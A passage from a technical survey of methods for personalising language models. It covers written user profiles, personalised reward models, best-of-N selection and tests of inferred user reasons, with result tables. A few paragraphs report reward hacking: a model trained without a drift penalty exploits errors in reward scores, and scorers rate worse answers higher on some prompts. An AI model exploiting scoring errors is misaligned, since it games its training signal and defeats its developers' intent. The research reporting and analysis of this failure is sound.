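The reward for the summary is $-\ell$. Before the answering model is itself trained, a summary that doesn't affect its preference between the responses has a loss of 0.69. One that raises the implied probability of the chosen response to 90% has a loss of 0.11. The summariser writes eight summaries for each user, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps keep the text readable. In an optional second stage, Chen and colleagues train the answering model to use the summaries.

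They also show that, with an ideal answering model, the loss falls as the summary adds information about the user's choice that the prompt doesn't provide. Including "Wants a correct answer" barely lowers the loss, because it rarely helps predict which of two responses the user will choose. On ELIX, a dataset of explanations for five levels of education, training cut the average summary from 536 tokens to 53, although the loss didn't directly penalise length. For one simulated user at the child's level, the summary included a preference for child-centric language and simple definitions. Telling the untrained summariser to be brief didn't improve accuracy, so the gain came from the content.

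Each user had four preference pairs in ELIX, four in Review and eight in Roleplay. Review contains media reviews that vary in sentiment and conciseness, and Roleplay has more complex personas. AlignX, a collection of forum discussions, has separate tests for different kinds of user information. The table gives the share of pairs in which that information shifted a small Llama model towards the response the user preferred. A method with no useful information would score about 50%.

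| Test | Raw history | Untrained summary | POPI summary | POPI, answering model also trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | 56.1% | 55.6% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Review | 51.1% | 51.9% | 91.8% | 95.8% |
| Roleplay | 53.1% | 53.3% | 54.8% | 72.4% |
| AlignX, from demographics | 58.3% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 90.4% |
| AlignX, from preference pairs | 49.3% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| AlignX, from the user's writing | 49.1% | 49.6% | 50.9% | 54.5% |

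The best results come from simulated users with simple tastes. Identifying one of five education levels takes at most 2.3 bits, and four preference labels can provide up to four bits. The eight pairs in Roleplay cover many unrelated topics and often have little to do with the traits being tested.

The AlignX results are more worrying, because the two tests closest to chance are the ones that require inferring preferences from choices or writing. The high scores come from demographics. Better summarising alone is unlikely to solve this. When Chen and colleagues trained the answering model on the raw history instead of a summary, it reached only 56.0% from preference pairs and 57.4% from writing. POPI reached 58.7% and 58.5% when it started from scores on 90 attributes, extracted using AlignX's own method.

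### Updating a profile as new choices arrive

POPI writes one summary per user and reuses it, on the assumption that tastes are stable. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, January 2026) presents AlignXplore+, which can revise a user's profile by reading the old version together with the latest choices, without having to reread the whole history.

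Liu and colleagues first built 540,000 supervised training examples from book purchases, news clicks and forum discussions. For each later choice a user made, a language model reads the user's early history and the options, but not the user's pick. It writes a profile relevant to that choice, and the system discards the profile if it fails to predict the pick. A strong model then merges the remaining profiles into one, which must predict most of the later choices. Merging is meant to prevent profiles that are too vague or that focus on one interest.

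Reinforcement learning on another 112,000 examples then refines the profile writer, which is based on Qwen3-8B. The immediate reward for a profile, $r(P)$, is the probability that a separate model, reading the profile, gives to the user's actual choice. An early profile $P_1$ also earns credit for the $G$ updated profiles that the writer produces from an early version:

$$R(P_1) = r(P_1) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(P_2^{(j)})$$

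The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future scores count. If $\gamma$ is 1, a narrow profile that scores 0.80 now but leads to updates averaging 0.60 totals 1.40. A broader profile that scores 0.75 at both stages totals 1.50, so training favours it. Removing the future term lowered accuracy on AlignX by 2.6 points when the system read the history in segments, and by 1.4 points when it read the whole history at once.

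Liu and colleagues ran nine tests. Four of them, and the average of all nine, were:

| What the predicting model used | News | Films | AlignX | Response style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 63.0% | 88.6% | 59.6% | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Raw history, after training to predict from it | 82.0% | 97.9% | 66.3% | 70.2% | 70.5% |
| Profile from untrained Qwen3-8B | 66.1% | 75.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 72.1% |
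| Profile from AlignXplore+ | 71.4% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 75.1% |
| AlignXplore+ profile, updated in segments | 71.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 73.2% |

Using a written profile instead of the raw history raised the average by 13 points, and training the profile writer added three more. Results differed greatly between tasks. For films, even an untrained model did much better with the raw history than with any profile, probably because a list of titles contains details that a short description leaves out. Profiles did better when the task was to choose between chatbot responses on style.

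### Choosing the reasons that fit the request

A user's profile usually contains more than any one request needs. User A's taste for formal drafts matters for a client letter but not for a recipe. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method of the same name that selects general kinds of reason for each request and uses them to interpret the user's history.

To find these kinds of reason, a model processed 66,018 cases, each with a user's history, a request and an answer suited to that user. For each case, it generated an explanation of why the user would accept the answer, citing evidence from the history. One case was a toaster review for someone whose earlier reviews described replacing cheap cookware with professional equipment. The model's reasons were that the answer matched the user's habit of upgrading, interest in practical benefits and attention to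 looks.

The 186,253 resulting rationales fell into 38 clusters, which Su and colleagues merged into 13 factors. These include cognitive load (whether an answer's complexity suits the user) and constraint consistency (whether the answer respects limits such as time and budget). Two graduate students judged 98% of a sample of 200 cases valid. This shows that the rationales fitted the evidence, but it doesn't show that users would have given the same reasons.

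For a new request, the answering model sees all 13 factors and some of the user's history. It writes a judgement of which factors are relevant, then a draft answer. The system removes each factor in turn and measures how much less probable the same text becomes:

$$\Delta_f = \max\big(0,\; \log p(y \mid \text{all factors}) - \log p(y \mid \text{all factors except } f)\big)$$

Here $y$ is either the relevance judgement or the draft. After rescaling, the judgement counts for 70% of a factor's score and the draft for 30%. The system keeps factors that score at least 80% of the top score and meet a minimum for relevance. The final prompt contains these factors and three or ten retrieved items from the user's history, depending on the task. The history is still necessary because a factor such as "constraint consistency" doesn't specify this user's budget.

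Some commercial models don't reveal the probabilities this calculation requires, so for them Su and colleagues ask the model to pick the factors directly. They also tried this on two small open models. Scores on LaMP-QA, a test of personalised answers to questions, were:

| What the answering model received | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.327 | 0.376 |
| Retrieved history | 0.416 | 0.445 |
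| History and randomly chosen factors | 0.428 | 0.497 |
| History and all 13 factors | 0.433 | 0.494 |
| History and factors picked by prompting | 0.403 | 0.467 |
| History and factors picked by removal | 0.442 | 0.511 |

Adding random factors produced about half of the full method's gain over retrieved history for Qwen, and about four-fifths for Gemma, so much of the benefit comes from general reminders about what to consider, and less from finding the right reasons for the request. Prompting Qwen to pick the factors gave worse results than using history alone. Prompting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, to pick them raised its score from 0.650 to 0.758, though giving it all 13 factors produced 0.742.

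### Profiles compared with raw history and learned vectors

Each of these methods can work with a small amount of information about a user, but most of them also learn from other people:

| Method | Information about each user | Learned from other users |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | 5 pieces of writing | Nothing |
| SynthesizeMe | 5 to 15 preference pairs | Instructions for writing profiles |
| POPI | 4 or 8 preference pairs in the simulated tests | 20,000 training examples per dataset |
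| AlignXplore+ | A history read whole or in segments | 652,000 training examples |
| PersonaFactor | 3 or 10 retrieved history items | 13 factors from 66,018 cases |

The alternatives to a written profile are to give the language model the user's history of choices, or to represent the user as a vector, a list of numbers that a model learns from those choices.

A profile's main advantage over raw history is that it is shorter. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) compared full histories, retrieved excerpts and summaries on 180 multiple-choice questions about simulated users, whose histories averaged 157,000 characters. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.4% correctly with the full history. It did equally well with about 5% of the text, retrieved by similarity to the request, and scored 50.0% with a summary of roughly the same length as the retrieved text. The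 4.4-point difference is not statistically significant, and with GPT-5.6-terra the summary matched the full history. Claude scored 70.0% when it saw only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, so the irrelevant text lowered its accuracy.

A model writing a summary has to guess what will matter later, so it can leave out something useful. One user had mentioned preferring modern skincare to traditional remedies, but most of the conversation was about art and the summary omitted the remark. Without it, both models chose the wrong answer to a question about ageing skin. Retrieval found the remark. Summaries did better than retrieval when a user's preference fitted their general type and worse when it didn't, though this is tentative because there were only 30 questions of each kind. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) found that summaries of the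 full history led to worse predictions of preferences on PRISM and answers to opinion surveys than no user information. Profiles written for the particular task did better.

Stronger models may benefit less from having a user's history summarised as preferences. *APeB* (2026) reports a test with 500 sessions in which an assistant had to identify the item a user would buy. Replacing the history with preferences extracted by GPT-5.2 raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points (six sessions) for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.9 (about ten sessions) for Qwen3-235B, and made no difference for GPT-5.2 itself.

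Neither profiles nor vectors are consistently more accurate. Ryan and colleagues compared SynthesizeMe with three methods that learn numerical representations of users: VPL, which infers a vector from a user's labelled pairs; PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of typical tastes; and GPO, which predicts new choices from embeddings of earlier ones. With the 8B model, SynthesizeMe reached 61.6% on Arena, against 54.9% to 56.7% for the others, but on PRISM it reached 55.2%, against 58.2% for VPL. With a 3B model, the best numerical method was more accurate on both datasets, perhaps because a model that small makes poor use of a written profile. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that GPO scored about 0.005 higher than a competing system on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, but GPO needed labelled choices from each user, while the other system needed only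 a written profile.

Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* that user vectors are easier to train than written profiles, because a user's next choice provides a clear target, whereas many different profiles of the same person can be valid. Their method, BLUE, combines the two by rewarding a written profile when its embedding is close to that of the item the user chose next and far from those of other items.

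Once written, a profile adds few tokens to each request. In Chen and colleagues' ELIX test, POPI's summary added 53 tokens per request, compared with 3,175 for the raw history. Leaving aside training, the summary uses fewer tokens overall from the second request onwards, even counting those the summariser reads. A vector is smaller still, taking up the space of a single token.

A profile can be moved to another model without retraining, unlike a vector. Chen and colleagues gave POPI's summaries to eight models not used in training, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the same models' answers without user information. Average win rates were 70.8% on ELIX, 79.9% on Review and 52.6% on Roleplay, all higher than with raw history. But DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw history on ELIX, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Roleplay with the summaries than without user information, with a win rate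 of 37.6%.

A profile written in words may not transfer to another model. When Chen and colleagues trained the summariser and the answering model in alternation, the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens, and their win rate with the original answering model was only 17%. The two models had apparently adapted to each other, so the text was almost as tied to one model as a vector would be. A profile's content can also limit transfer. Liu and colleagues found that profiles from forum discussions predicted news choices 74.9% of the time, but profiles from news clicks predicted preferences between forum responses only 51.1% of the time.

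A user can read a profile and correct it, which is impractical with a vector. Chen and colleagues mention this advantage but didn't test it. In the earlier experiments with films and moral dilemmas, letting people edit sentences about their tastes improved predictions only modestly. Editing the profile may also not be enough to change the responses, because SynthesizeMe and PersonaFactor put past choices or texts in the prompt too. If A deletes "prefers formal answers", the formal examples remain. A system that periodically rebuilds the profile from the full history could also restore the deleted sentence.

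Hayashi and Shin found a related problem when simulated users asked the assistant to forget a preference. Accuracy on these questions was 16.7 points lower with retrieval than with the full history, and 33.3 points lower with summaries, because the shortened text could keep the preference but lose the request to forget it. They conclude that a system must apply such requests to the stored history itself.

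## Scoring answers against one user's reasons

To train a model on what one user wants, a system has to turn its information about that user into scores for new answers. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, while a generative reward model first writes an evaluation and bases the score on it. According to *E-GenRM* (2026), some generative reward models write new scoring criteria for every prompt. A personalised one also has to fit the criteria to the user.

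### Writing criteria for one user

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a personalised reward model of this kind from Alibaba. The model takes a prompt, the candidate responses, three of the user's past preference pairs and any preferences the user has stated. It then generates a persona suited to the situation, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each response. The criteria can change between prompts because the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

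One user asked for music recommendations and, separately, whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions. The weights, out of 100, were:

| Criterion | Music | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Factual accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Clear writing | 15 | 20 |
| Creativity | 10 | – |
| Range of ideas | 10 | – |
| Philosophical engagement | – | 15 |
| Values | 10 | 5 |
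| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The weight on values falls from 10 to 5 for the second question, even though, according to the analysis written for that question, this user cares more about values when the subject is ethical. A written evaluation can therefore seem to explain a score that it didn't determine.

Training has three stages. First, OpenAI's o3 writes evaluations using both past choices and stated preferences, and a Llama model learns to imitate the successful ones. Next comes reinforcement learning without the stated preferences, which the model has to infer from past choices. Its reward is

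$$R = 0.5\,C + O$$

where $C$, from 0 to 1, is a judge model's rating of how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences (or ones a model has inferred, if the user stated none). $O$ is 1 if the chosen response gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. An evaluation that picks the right response for irrelevant reasons earns 1.0, while one that covers every stated preference but picks the wrong response earns 0.5. The third stage gradually adds harder pairs and drops $C$ from the reward.

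Zhang and colleagues tested the stages on the Arena and PRISM sets that Ryan and colleagues had filtered for SynthesizeMe. After imitation alone, the 8B model predicted users' choices correctly 66.8% of the time on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM. Rewarding only coverage of the stated preferences raised this to 69.1% and 60.9%, so learning the reasons helped predict the choices. Rewarding only correct choices worked better, reaching 70.2% and 62.7%. Combining the two rewards added another 0.9 and 1.1 points, gains about the size of the margins of error.

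### P-GenRM's results, and help from similar users

All the models in this table are Llama 3.1 8B, except o3:

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, in the prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| P-GenRM's instructions, no training | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| o3 with P-GenRM's instructions | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
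| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 evaluations per response | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations plus 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The standard errors are about two points for Arena and under one for PRISM. P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model is 5.5 points on Arena and 2 on PRISM, but it depends on having enough past choices from each user. On Arena, P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one preference pair per user and 64.6% with two, both below the pooled model. Its score was no higher with four pairs than with three.

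The last two rows use extra computation at the time of scoring. P-GenRM's evaluations vary from one attempt to the next, so averaging several gives a steadier score. It can also borrow from other people. Zhang and colleagues sorted users into 50 groups by the personas inferred for them, then adjusted each group's centre to predict its members' choices better. For a new user, the system finds the nearest group and evaluates the response again as if for the most similar users in it. With $m$ evaluations for the user and $n$ for similar users, the final score is

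$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s'_j$$

Each sum is an average, so the similar users together count as much as the user, however many there are. With 16 evaluations for the user, adding eight similar users raised accuracy on Arena from 73.9% to 75.9%, but adding 16 similar users lowered it to 72.6%. Their total weight was the same in both cases, so the second eight were probably too different from the user. Using only the eight similar users gave 66.9%, slightly below the pooled model. Sixteen more evaluations for the user worked about as well as eight evaluations for similar users, so the main benefit of including similar users is needing fewer evaluations.

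A method that borrows from groups of users could work poorly for small groups. On PRISM, where groups had between 18 and 930 test pairs, P-GenRM's average accuracy was 65.2% when groups were weighted equally and 65.3% when pairs were weighted equally. Accuracy for individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%.

Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train a Llama 8B assistant. Three judge models, rather than users, rated its answers for personalisation at 3.35 out of 5. The assistant scored 2.95 before training, and a model nearly nine times its size scored 3.16 without this training.

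### Criticising each step of the reasoning

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, score the reasoning that leads to an answer, whereas P-GenRM scores the finished answer. In their example, a user who is uncomfortable sharing a real-time location asks how to keep family updated. A service that sends the user's location on arrival meets the literal request, but it also builds up a log of the user's movements, which someone who values privacy would probably object to as well.

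The DeepPref dataset contains 3,000 scenarios, each with a stated preference and an open-ended question. A language model played five experts (a sociologist, a psychologist, a pragmatist, a teacher and a contrarian), who each suggested possible reasons for the preference. The system extended the promising suggestions step by step. Another model, such as GPT-4.1, then critiqued each step and scored it between −1 and 1.

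No user confirmed any of these inferences. Under the scoring instructions, an inference should make a "creative, plausible, and non-obvious leap" from the stated preference to the implied one. But people's reasons are often obvious, so a creative but wrong inference could score higher than an obvious, correct one.

A reward model learns from DeepPref to write a critique of each step and then a score. These scores address what Li and colleagues call the zero-advantage problem. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, generates several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

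$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages answer $i$. If every answer scores 0.8, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, even if some of them rest on careless assumptions.

Step scores can separate two answers that are equally good overall. Suppose their first steps score 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training favours the higher-scoring step. If both second steps score 0.6, training treats them equally. The calculation uses only the scores, but the critique affects them because the reward model writes it first and bases each score on it. Training compares steps by their position in the text, so when steps differ in length, it can compare one answer's first step with another's second.

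Li and colleagues tested several kinds of training on 300 new scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge:

| Training | Served an unstated preference | Risked misleading the user |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 75.0% | 34.7% |
| GRPO, one score per answer | 70.3% | 30.7% |
| GRPO, one critique and score per answer | 74.7% | 30.7% |
| GRPO, a score for each step | 73.0% | 34.0% |
| Full method, a critique and score for each step | 76.3% | 32.3% |

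Adding a written critique to the single score helped in 13 more scenarios. Critiquing each step instead of each answer helped in only five more, and five more answers risked misleading the user. The misleading-risk column is hard to interpret because the paper's appendix gives the same judging instructions for it as for thoughtfulness, presumably by mistake. On PrefEval, an existing test of whether models follow stated preferences, the full method satisfied an unstated preference 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the untrained model prompted to reason first. When people rated longer conversations, the full method averaged 3.92 out of 5 and the best alternative 3.86.

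### Weights without a written reason

Written evaluations take time to generate, and a persona based on one choice can be worded as confidently as one based on fifty. Lee and colleagues avoid both problems with variational reward factorisation, which represents a user's tastes only as numbers. As in FaST, each response gets $K$ scores that are the same for everyone, and each user weights them differently. In their method, the user's own score is a weighted average of the $K$ scores, and nobody decides in advance what those scores measure. Training finds a set of scores (8 or 12 of them in the main tests) that predicts people's choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later read examples of choices and gave the scores labels such as "Conversational & Natural", but the labels aren't used in scoring.

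To estimate the weights, the method turns each of the user's past choices into a bell curve. The curve's centre $\mu_i$ marks a position in a space of possible tastes, and its variance $\sigma_i^2$ shows how vague the evidence is. The curves combine into one for the user:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one choice points to position 1 with variance 1, and another to position 3 with variance 4, the combined position is 1.4 and the variance 0.8, because the clearer choice, with the lower variance, counts for more. Each of the $K$ scores has its own curve, learned from the whole population, and the user's weights are highest for the scores whose curves are most like their own. Even someone with one past choice can therefore benefit from patterns in other people's tastes.

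The variance shrinks with every new choice, even when choices conflict. Two choices at positions −2 and 2, each with variance 1, give a combined variance of 0.5, just as two matching choices would. Lee and colleagues say that varied tastes should make an estimate less certain, but this formula does that only if the individual choices have high variances.

A second calculation handles uncertainty about a particular pair:

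$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_\Delta$ is the chosen response's average lead over the rejected one, using the user's weights, and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is the variance of that lead across the $K$ scores. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two scores, with leads of 4 and −1. The average lead is 1.5 and the variance is 6.25, so the predicted probability is 69%. If both leads were 1.5, it would be 82%. The correction never changes which response wins, but it moves predictions closer to 50% and reduces the influence of pairs whose leads vary across the scores.

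On PRISM, the method was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model. P-GenRM's 65.3% is not comparable because it comes from a larger model and different pairs. The clearer gain was in calibration, with the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. Once the model has read a user's past choices, calculating the weights takes less than a thousandth of a second.

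### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts better answers

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test around what particular users wanted from an answer. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each with a list of about five points that mattered to the person asking. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response to satisfy those points and a rejected response to avoid them. Human annotators scored the chosen responses between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 on the user's points, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

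Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equal in general quality, but the annotators rated the chosen responses 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness and about 0.3 points higher for accuracy. A reward model could therefore often pick the right response without any information about the user. The general reward models in the main test had to do this, because they were given no user history. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% across three subject areas, and most of the others scored between 60% and 75%.

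With the user's actual list of criteria, Gemini's accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Applying the criteria was easy, at least for the model that had written the responses from them, so the hard part is working out what they are. Giving general reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into criteria, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no history.

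Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that did well on the benchmark led to better answers. They used six reward models in two ways: to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and to train that model. A judge model given the user's list then graded the answers. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. For the Arena and PRISM sets, the correlations were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14. With only six models, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.89. The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy led to the best answers, but the one with the lowest came second in both tests.

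Training against two of the six reward models made the answers worse. Ma and colleagues had applied no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the language model could exploit errors in the scores.

### Why picking the best of many answers can fail

Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers, personalises the output without retraining the language model. It is harder than choosing between two answers. In *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark of varied preferences, the best conventional reward model for chat chose correctly in 73% of pairs but only 56% of larger sets. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a larger set contains more wrong answers.

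Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, work out when extra answers help. A perfect scorer gains from each one, but by less and less. If answers have average quality $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected quality of the best of $N$ is at most

$$\mu + c\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$$

where $c$ is a constant. By this formula, five answers give about 69% of the gain available from 30. An imperfect scorer gets only part of the gain, roughly in proportion to the correlation between its scores and true quality. If the correlation is zero, picking by score is no better than picking at random, and if it is negative, more answers make the result worse.

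Zhang and He found two common failures in personalised scorers. In user-level collapse, a scorer gives nearly the same score to everything for some users, so its choice is almost random. In query-level reward hacking, the scores for some prompts run opposite to true quality. If $\alpha$ is the share of users with the first problem and $\beta$ the share of prompts with the second, the gain from a perfect scorer shrinks by a factor of

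$$(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\rho_+ - \beta\,|\rho_-|\big]$$

where $\rho_+$ is the average correlation on the good prompts and $\rho_-$ on the bad ones. Suppose these are 0.5 and −0.3. With 15% of users and 25% of prompts affected, the system gets 26% of the possible gain. With no users and 6% of prompts affected, it gets 45%.

The experiments covered five writing tasks, including headlines and product reviews, for the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. They measured an answer's true quality by its word overlap with what the user had written. A single scorer pooled across users was stable but often wrong. On scholarly titles, its scores tended to be higher for worse answers on 46% of prompts. In one test with 30 candidate headlines, its picks had an average overlap of 0.316, compared with 0.376 for random picks and 0.594 for perfect ones. A separate scorer for each user was more accurate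 on average, but on product reviews it collapsed for a quarter of users. Collapse was most common when a user's candidate answers differed little in quality, which left the scorer little to learn from.

Combining several scorers reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), and running them all is expensive. Zhang and He instead train each user's scorer to predict both an answer's quality, $m$, and its own uncertainty, $v$. If the answer's true quality is $q$, the main part of the loss is

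$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln v + \frac{(q-m)^2}{v}\right)$$

An answer with an uncertainty of 4 has a quarter as much influence on the quality estimate as one with an uncertainty of 1. This keeps the scorer from distorting its other estimates to fit examples it predicts poorly, although those examples could reflect an unusual taste as easily as a corrupted label. The first term keeps the scorer from assigning high uncertainty to every answer. The system uses only the quality estimate to pick answers.

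This cut the average share of collapsed users across the five tasks from 15% to zero, and the average share of prompts with reversed scores from 25% to 6%. With 30 candidates, the new scorer closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect picks. It still needs a long history for each user. When Zhang and He trained it on a tenth of each user's headline data, its picks were only slightly better than random.

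A judge model with a written persona, similar to SynthesizeMe, chose the headline closer to the user's own 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The judge was a small model, and a user might like a headline that shares few words with the one they wrote, so this is weak evidence against scoring from written personas in general.

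## Testing whether an inferred reason is the right one

Scoring answers against a user's reasons helps only if the reasons are right, and a wrong reason can also fit the user's choice. *From Weights to Words* gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, but a scholarship or a habit of picking whatever comes first in the alphabet would fit the choice equally well.

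### Three reasons for one choice

Suppose user E picks the shorter of two answers. The short answer is also correct and free of emoji, while the long one has emoji and a factual error. E might like short answers, dislike emoji or want the facts to be right. Two further comparisons, in which these features no longer occur together, can separate the three reasons:

| | Short answer | Long answer | If E likes brevity | If E dislikes emoji | If E wants accuracy |
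|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | No emoji, correct | Emoji, error | Short | Short | Short |
| Comparison 1 | Emoji, error | No emoji, correct | Short | Long | Long |
| Comparison 2 | Emoji, correct | No emoji, error | Short | Long | Short |

Each reason now predicts a different pair of choices. If E picks the short answer and then the long one, none of the three reasons fits, which suggests that E chose by mistake or that the list is missing a reason.

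People don't always choose the way their reasons suggest, so the result is a probability. Say the three reasons start out equally likely and each correctly predicts E's choice 90% of the time. If E picks the long answer and then the short one, the probability that E wants accuracy is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.82$$

However, the reasons are probably not equally likely at the start. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of Arena users prefer shorter responses, 46% dislike emoji and 84% put at least some weight on accuracy. Although these groups overlap, the percentages can serve as rough starting odds of 9 to 46 to 84. If E then picks the short answer in both comparisons, the probability that E likes brevity is only 48%, and accuracy is just as likely because far more users value it. Repeating comparison 1 and getting the short answer again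 would raise the probability of brevity to 89%. Brevity needs the most evidence because it is the least common of the three reasons, even though it is the obvious explanation for choosing a short answer.

### Five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest

| Test | What the reason has to do | How a wrong reason can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Explain the choice it was written for | Almost any difference between the answers will fit |
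| Prediction | Predict other choices by the same user | It usually occurs together with the real reason |
| Reconstruction | Lead a model to what the user actually said or did | It gives away the action without explaining it |
| Controlled edit | Change the choice when an editor adds or removes the supposed cause | The edit changes something else as well |
| Confirmation | Match what the user says the reason was | The user is mistaken, or accepts a plausible suggestion |

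When features occur together, as they did in user C's choices, an inferred reason can predict the choices and still be wrong. Movva and colleagues therefore caution that the features they found correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

Even unlimited data on someone's behaviour would leave a gap. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$. Every planner has an opposite, $-p$, which treats each reward as if its sign were reversed, so

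$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who likes short answers and always picks the answer they like more makes the same choices as someone who dislikes short answers and always picks the answer they like less. Favouring the simpler explanation doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two are about equally complex. Only an assumption about how people choose can rule one of them out. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, and any test based on choices needs a similar assumption.

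### Recon: reconstructing what the user did

A model that explains an action after seeing it can easily produce a rationalisation, a justification that didn't lead to the action. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who orders orange juice at a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would more naturally lead to water, whereas "I like orange juice" explains the particular choice.

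Recon tests an explanation of a user's reply by checking how closely a model can reproduce the reply from it. A language model reads the conversation and the reply, then writes four trains of thought that could have led to the reply, without quoting it. For each one, a model that sees only the conversation and the train of thought tries to write the reply. A judge model compares these attempts with the real reply on style, intent and values, and Recon keeps the train of thought that produced the closest match. This test is more demanding than predicting which of two responses a user prefers, because a model given a useless explanation would still guess the preferred response half the time.

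Zhu and colleagues tested Recon on two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. To predict what a person would say next, a model read eight of that person's earlier replies in similar conversations, each with an explanation. The explanations Recon selected led to better predictions than a single unchecked explanation did in 54.7% of decided comparisons with Qwen3-8B and 53.5% with GPT-5-mini.

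The same judge model both selected the explanations and graded the predictions. When a model from another company graded the Qwen3-8B predictions, Recon's win rate fell to 52.1%, with a clear advantage only for the Supreme Court. Two human raters who compared 100 pairs of GPT-5-mini's predictions favoured Recon more strongly, at 60.7%, but agreed with each other only 68% of the time.

The explanations contained information specific to each person. In the Supreme Court test, Recon won 61.3% of comparisons when the examples came from the justice whose words the model was predicting, and 49.0% when they came from someone else.

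Zhu and colleagues also used the reconstruction score as a reward for training the model that writes the explanations. On Prime Minister's Questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 59.4% to 70.0%, but Qwen3-8B reached only 50.0% after the same training. They also trained a model to write the reasoning and the reply together, rewarding it only for the reply. When used as examples for later predictions, its reasoning had a win rate of only 38.4% against unchecked explanations. Reasoning that accompanies a correct prediction is therefore not necessarily a good explanation.

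An explanation can reconstruct a choice perfectly without giving a reason for it, as "I want orange juice" would in the café example. Recon forbids quoting the reply and penalises repeating it during training, but an explanation can still hint at the action. Reconstruction also can't distinguish "I like orange juice" from "my doctor told me to drink orange juice". Zhu and colleagues say that reconstruction does not establish that an explanation matches the user's true reasoning.

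In one experiment the true reasoning was available, because GPT-5-mini played the person. Examples with its own reasoning led to better predictions than examples with Qwen3-8B's explanations in 56.4% of decided comparisons. GPT-5-mini is also the stronger model, so its reasoning may have helped because it was better written. The experiment didn't test whether Recon would have picked the explanations closest to GPT-5-mini's own reasoning.

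### RewardExplainer: editing the supposed cause

A controlled edit tests a reason by changing only the feature that the reason names. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to explain a reward model's scores. Its explainer reads two responses and proposes mechanisms for why the reward model scored one higher, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context".

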